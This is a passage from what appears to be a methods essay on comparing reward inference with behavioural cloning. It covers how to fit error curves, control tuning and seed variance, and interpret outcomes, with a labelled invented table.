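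Brehmer and colleagues ran an analogous control. They trained networks to predict how rigid objects move and collide, which doesn't depend on the direction a scene faces. A network with this symmetry built in, so that rotating the input rotated its prediction, needed less data than an ordinary network. But the ordinary network became just as data-efficient when they trained it on randomly rotated copies of the scenes for thousands of passes through the data. With practically unlimited data, the symmetric network still had about half the ordinary network's error at every compute budget they tried.

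If rewards work like symmetries, simulated pretraining would need the same number of demonstrations as reward inference but more compute. The analogy isn't exact, because a rotated scene is always correct, while a simulated expert is only as realistic as the reward prior and the planner.

### Fitting the error curves

Two learners can differ in how quickly they improve as well as in how good they are at one size of data set. A common way to describe this is

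error(n) = E + A / n^α

where n is the number of demonstrations, E is the floor that remains with unlimited data, A sets the scale and α is the rate of improvement. The *invented* data below compare a clone with three reward learners. Each cell gives the shortfall in return, and the brackets give the saving at that level of error.

| Demonstrations | Clone | Reward learner with smaller A | Reward learner with larger α | Reward learner with higher E |
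|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.200 | 0.100 (4) | 0.100 (4) | 0.100 (4) |
| 64 | 0.100 | 0.050 (4) | 0.035 (8) | 0.070 (2) |
| 256 | 0.050 | 0.025 (4) | 0.0125 (16) | 0.055 (0.8) |
| 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.0125 (4) | 0.0044 (32) | 0.0475 (0.3) |

With n demonstrations, the clone's error is 0.8/√n, and the three reward learners' errors are 0.4/√n, 0.8/n^0.75 and 0.04 + 0.24/√n. At 16 demonstrations, each reward learner has half the clone's error, and the clone would need four times as many demonstrations to match it. Only larger data sets can distinguish the three learners. As n grows, the first learner's fourfold saving in demonstrations stays constant, the second's keeps growing, and the third does worse than the clone after about 196 demonstrations.

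When the floors and rates are equal, the saving is (A_clone / A_reward)^(1/α), which here is (0.8/0.4)² = 4. If the rates or floors differ, the saving varies with the level of performance, so the experimenters should report it at several levels.

A method that improves faster with more data can start out worse. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025), a network with built-in symmetry improved faster at predicting molecular properties as data increased than one trained on rotated copies, but it sometimes did worse with little data. An experiment that used only small datasets could have favoured the wrong method.

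An error floor is easy to mistake for a slow rate of improvement. If we fit a straight line to the first three points of the last column on logarithmic axes, the rate is 0.22, and extending the line gives an error of 0.009 with a million demonstrations. The true error would be just above 0.04.

Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, seem to have found a gap between a cloned policy and its expert that more data does not close. They cloned a simulated expert at Klask, a two-player board game with magnetic pegs, using between 80,000 and 5 million recorded steps. With more data, the clone predicted the expert's held-out actions steadily better (R² rose from 0.44 to 0.67), but its goal difference stayed about 0.015 per episode below the expert's. They attribute this gap to compounding error, but the policy had only two layers of 64 units, so it may also have been too small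 to play like the expert. Repeating the test with larger networks would help to separate these explanations.

To fit the curves, the experimenters can start from the procedure that Brehmer and colleagues used for compute. That team minimised a Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, between predicted and observed log errors, starting the search from many initial values. They used cross-validation to decide whether to include a floor, and refitted the curve to 10,000 resamples of the data to obtain confidence intervals.

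For the reward experiment, I would use the smaller data sets to fit three versions to the clone and the reward learner together, letting only A, only α or only E differ between the two. I would then use each version to predict the results at 512 and 1,024 demonstrations. In the invented table, the three reward learners' errors at 1,024 differ by up to a factor of 11, so the held-out points should distinguish them well.

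The formula may not fit. Brehmer and colleagues found no convincing law for how error fell with the amount of unique data, although their compute curves fitted well. If the formula doesn't fit, the experimenters can still find the saving by interpolating between neighbouring demonstration counts, but they can't use this method to make predictions beyond the largest data set.

### Tuning, seeds and saturated scores

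Uneven tuning can create a false trend. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, formulas for how performance changes with model size and data. Only 28 described their curve-fitting method. In the authors' own language-model experiments, the best learning rate for models with 12 million parameters was four times the best rate for models with 1 billion. Using one rate for every size changed the fitted law greatly, as did leaving out the largest models.

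Each learner should get the same number of tuning trials at every model size and demonstration count. The trials could use a separate set of towns, and the settings would then stay fixed for the main test. Choosing settings by the true score in the test towns would give the learners information that an engineer wouldn't have. Demonstrations can be held back for tuning, but they must count towards n.

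Differences between training seeds limit how small a saving the experiment can detect. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, report that changing only the random initialisation can change a language model's loss by up to 4%. If error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, reducing it by 4% takes about 9% more demonstrations. If error falls as 1/n^0.1, the same reduction takes about 50% more, so a difference caused only by the seed could look like a substantial saving.

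Seeds can matter far more in control tasks. When Sohm and colleagues trained Klask players from scratch, rewarding only goals, two of five runs ended about half of their episodes by steering into their own goal, and the other three did so in 18–29% of episodes. In a preliminary comparison with one seed, starting from a clone seemed to harm training with more detailed rewards. The effect disappeared when they used five seeds and a different opponent.

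The experiment should repeat the training as well as the curve fit, and confidence intervals for the saving should come from resampling whole training runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) used 30 seeds to fit its curves but trained only one model for each combination of size and data. Those seeds test whether the fitting procedure is stable, but not whether a second training run would have moved the points.

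When both methods score near the maximum, a lasting saving in data can seem to have vanished. Suppose a clone fails on 2% of deliveries and a reward learner on 1%. The gap is only one percentage point, but if failure rates fall as 1/√n, the clone would still need four times as many demonstrations to match the reward learner. With 50 test deliveries and a success rate of 90%, the standard error is about four points, so measuring a one-point gap would take thousands of deliveries. Excess travel cost would be a more sensitive measure than success or failure.

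Some tasks can't distinguish the methods. *GRACE* (2025) used a language model to infer rewards from eight demonstrations per task in BabyAI, a set of simple instruction-following games, and compared the results with GAIL, which had 2,000 demonstrations per task. In training on all the tasks together, success rates were 92% for GRACE and 31% for GAIL. On three individual tasks both reached 100%, which doesn't show how few demonstrations either needed. On a colour-sorting task both scored zero, but so did reinforcement learning on the true reward, so the planner was at fault. The apparent 250-fold saving also comes from comparing two reward learners, only one of which had a pretrained language model. Behavioural cloning with the same language model would be a more informative comparison.

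### What each outcome would mean

Several of these outcomes could occur together. The table applies when scores are unsaturated. Its rows on simulated demonstrations also require a pretrained policy that passed the check against exact Bayesian predictions.

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The saving falls to about 1 as both networks grow, on short and long tasks | Reward inference mainly helps small models |
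| The saving levels off above 1 and is the same at every level of performance | Rewards save a constant share of the demonstrations |
| The saving grows as the required performance rises, with equal floors | Reward inference learns at a faster rate |
| The saving is larger on long tasks at every model size | Reward inference helps most when actions have distant consequences |
| The saving survives with a small reward network and a large policy, but not when both are large | The saving depends on restricting the rewards |
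| Cloning overtakes the learned planner but not the exact one | Planning errors limit reward inference, and better planners could restore the saving |
| Only pretrained clones catch up | General pretraining can supply a comparable prior |
| A clone with equal practice catches up | The gain came from practice |
| A clone with generic regularisers catches up | The gain came from ordinary regularisation |
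| The clone pretrained on simulated demonstrations catches up on both tests, and the placebo doesn't | The gain came from the reward prior, and planning at test time is unnecessary |
| That clone catches up in the original town but not after the dynamics change | The prior explains the saving, and planning at test time explains the transfer |
| That clone falls behind even in the original town | Planning at test time helps beyond supplying a prior |
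| The confidence interval for the saving includes both 1.25 and 2 at the largest size | The experiment hasn't settled the question |
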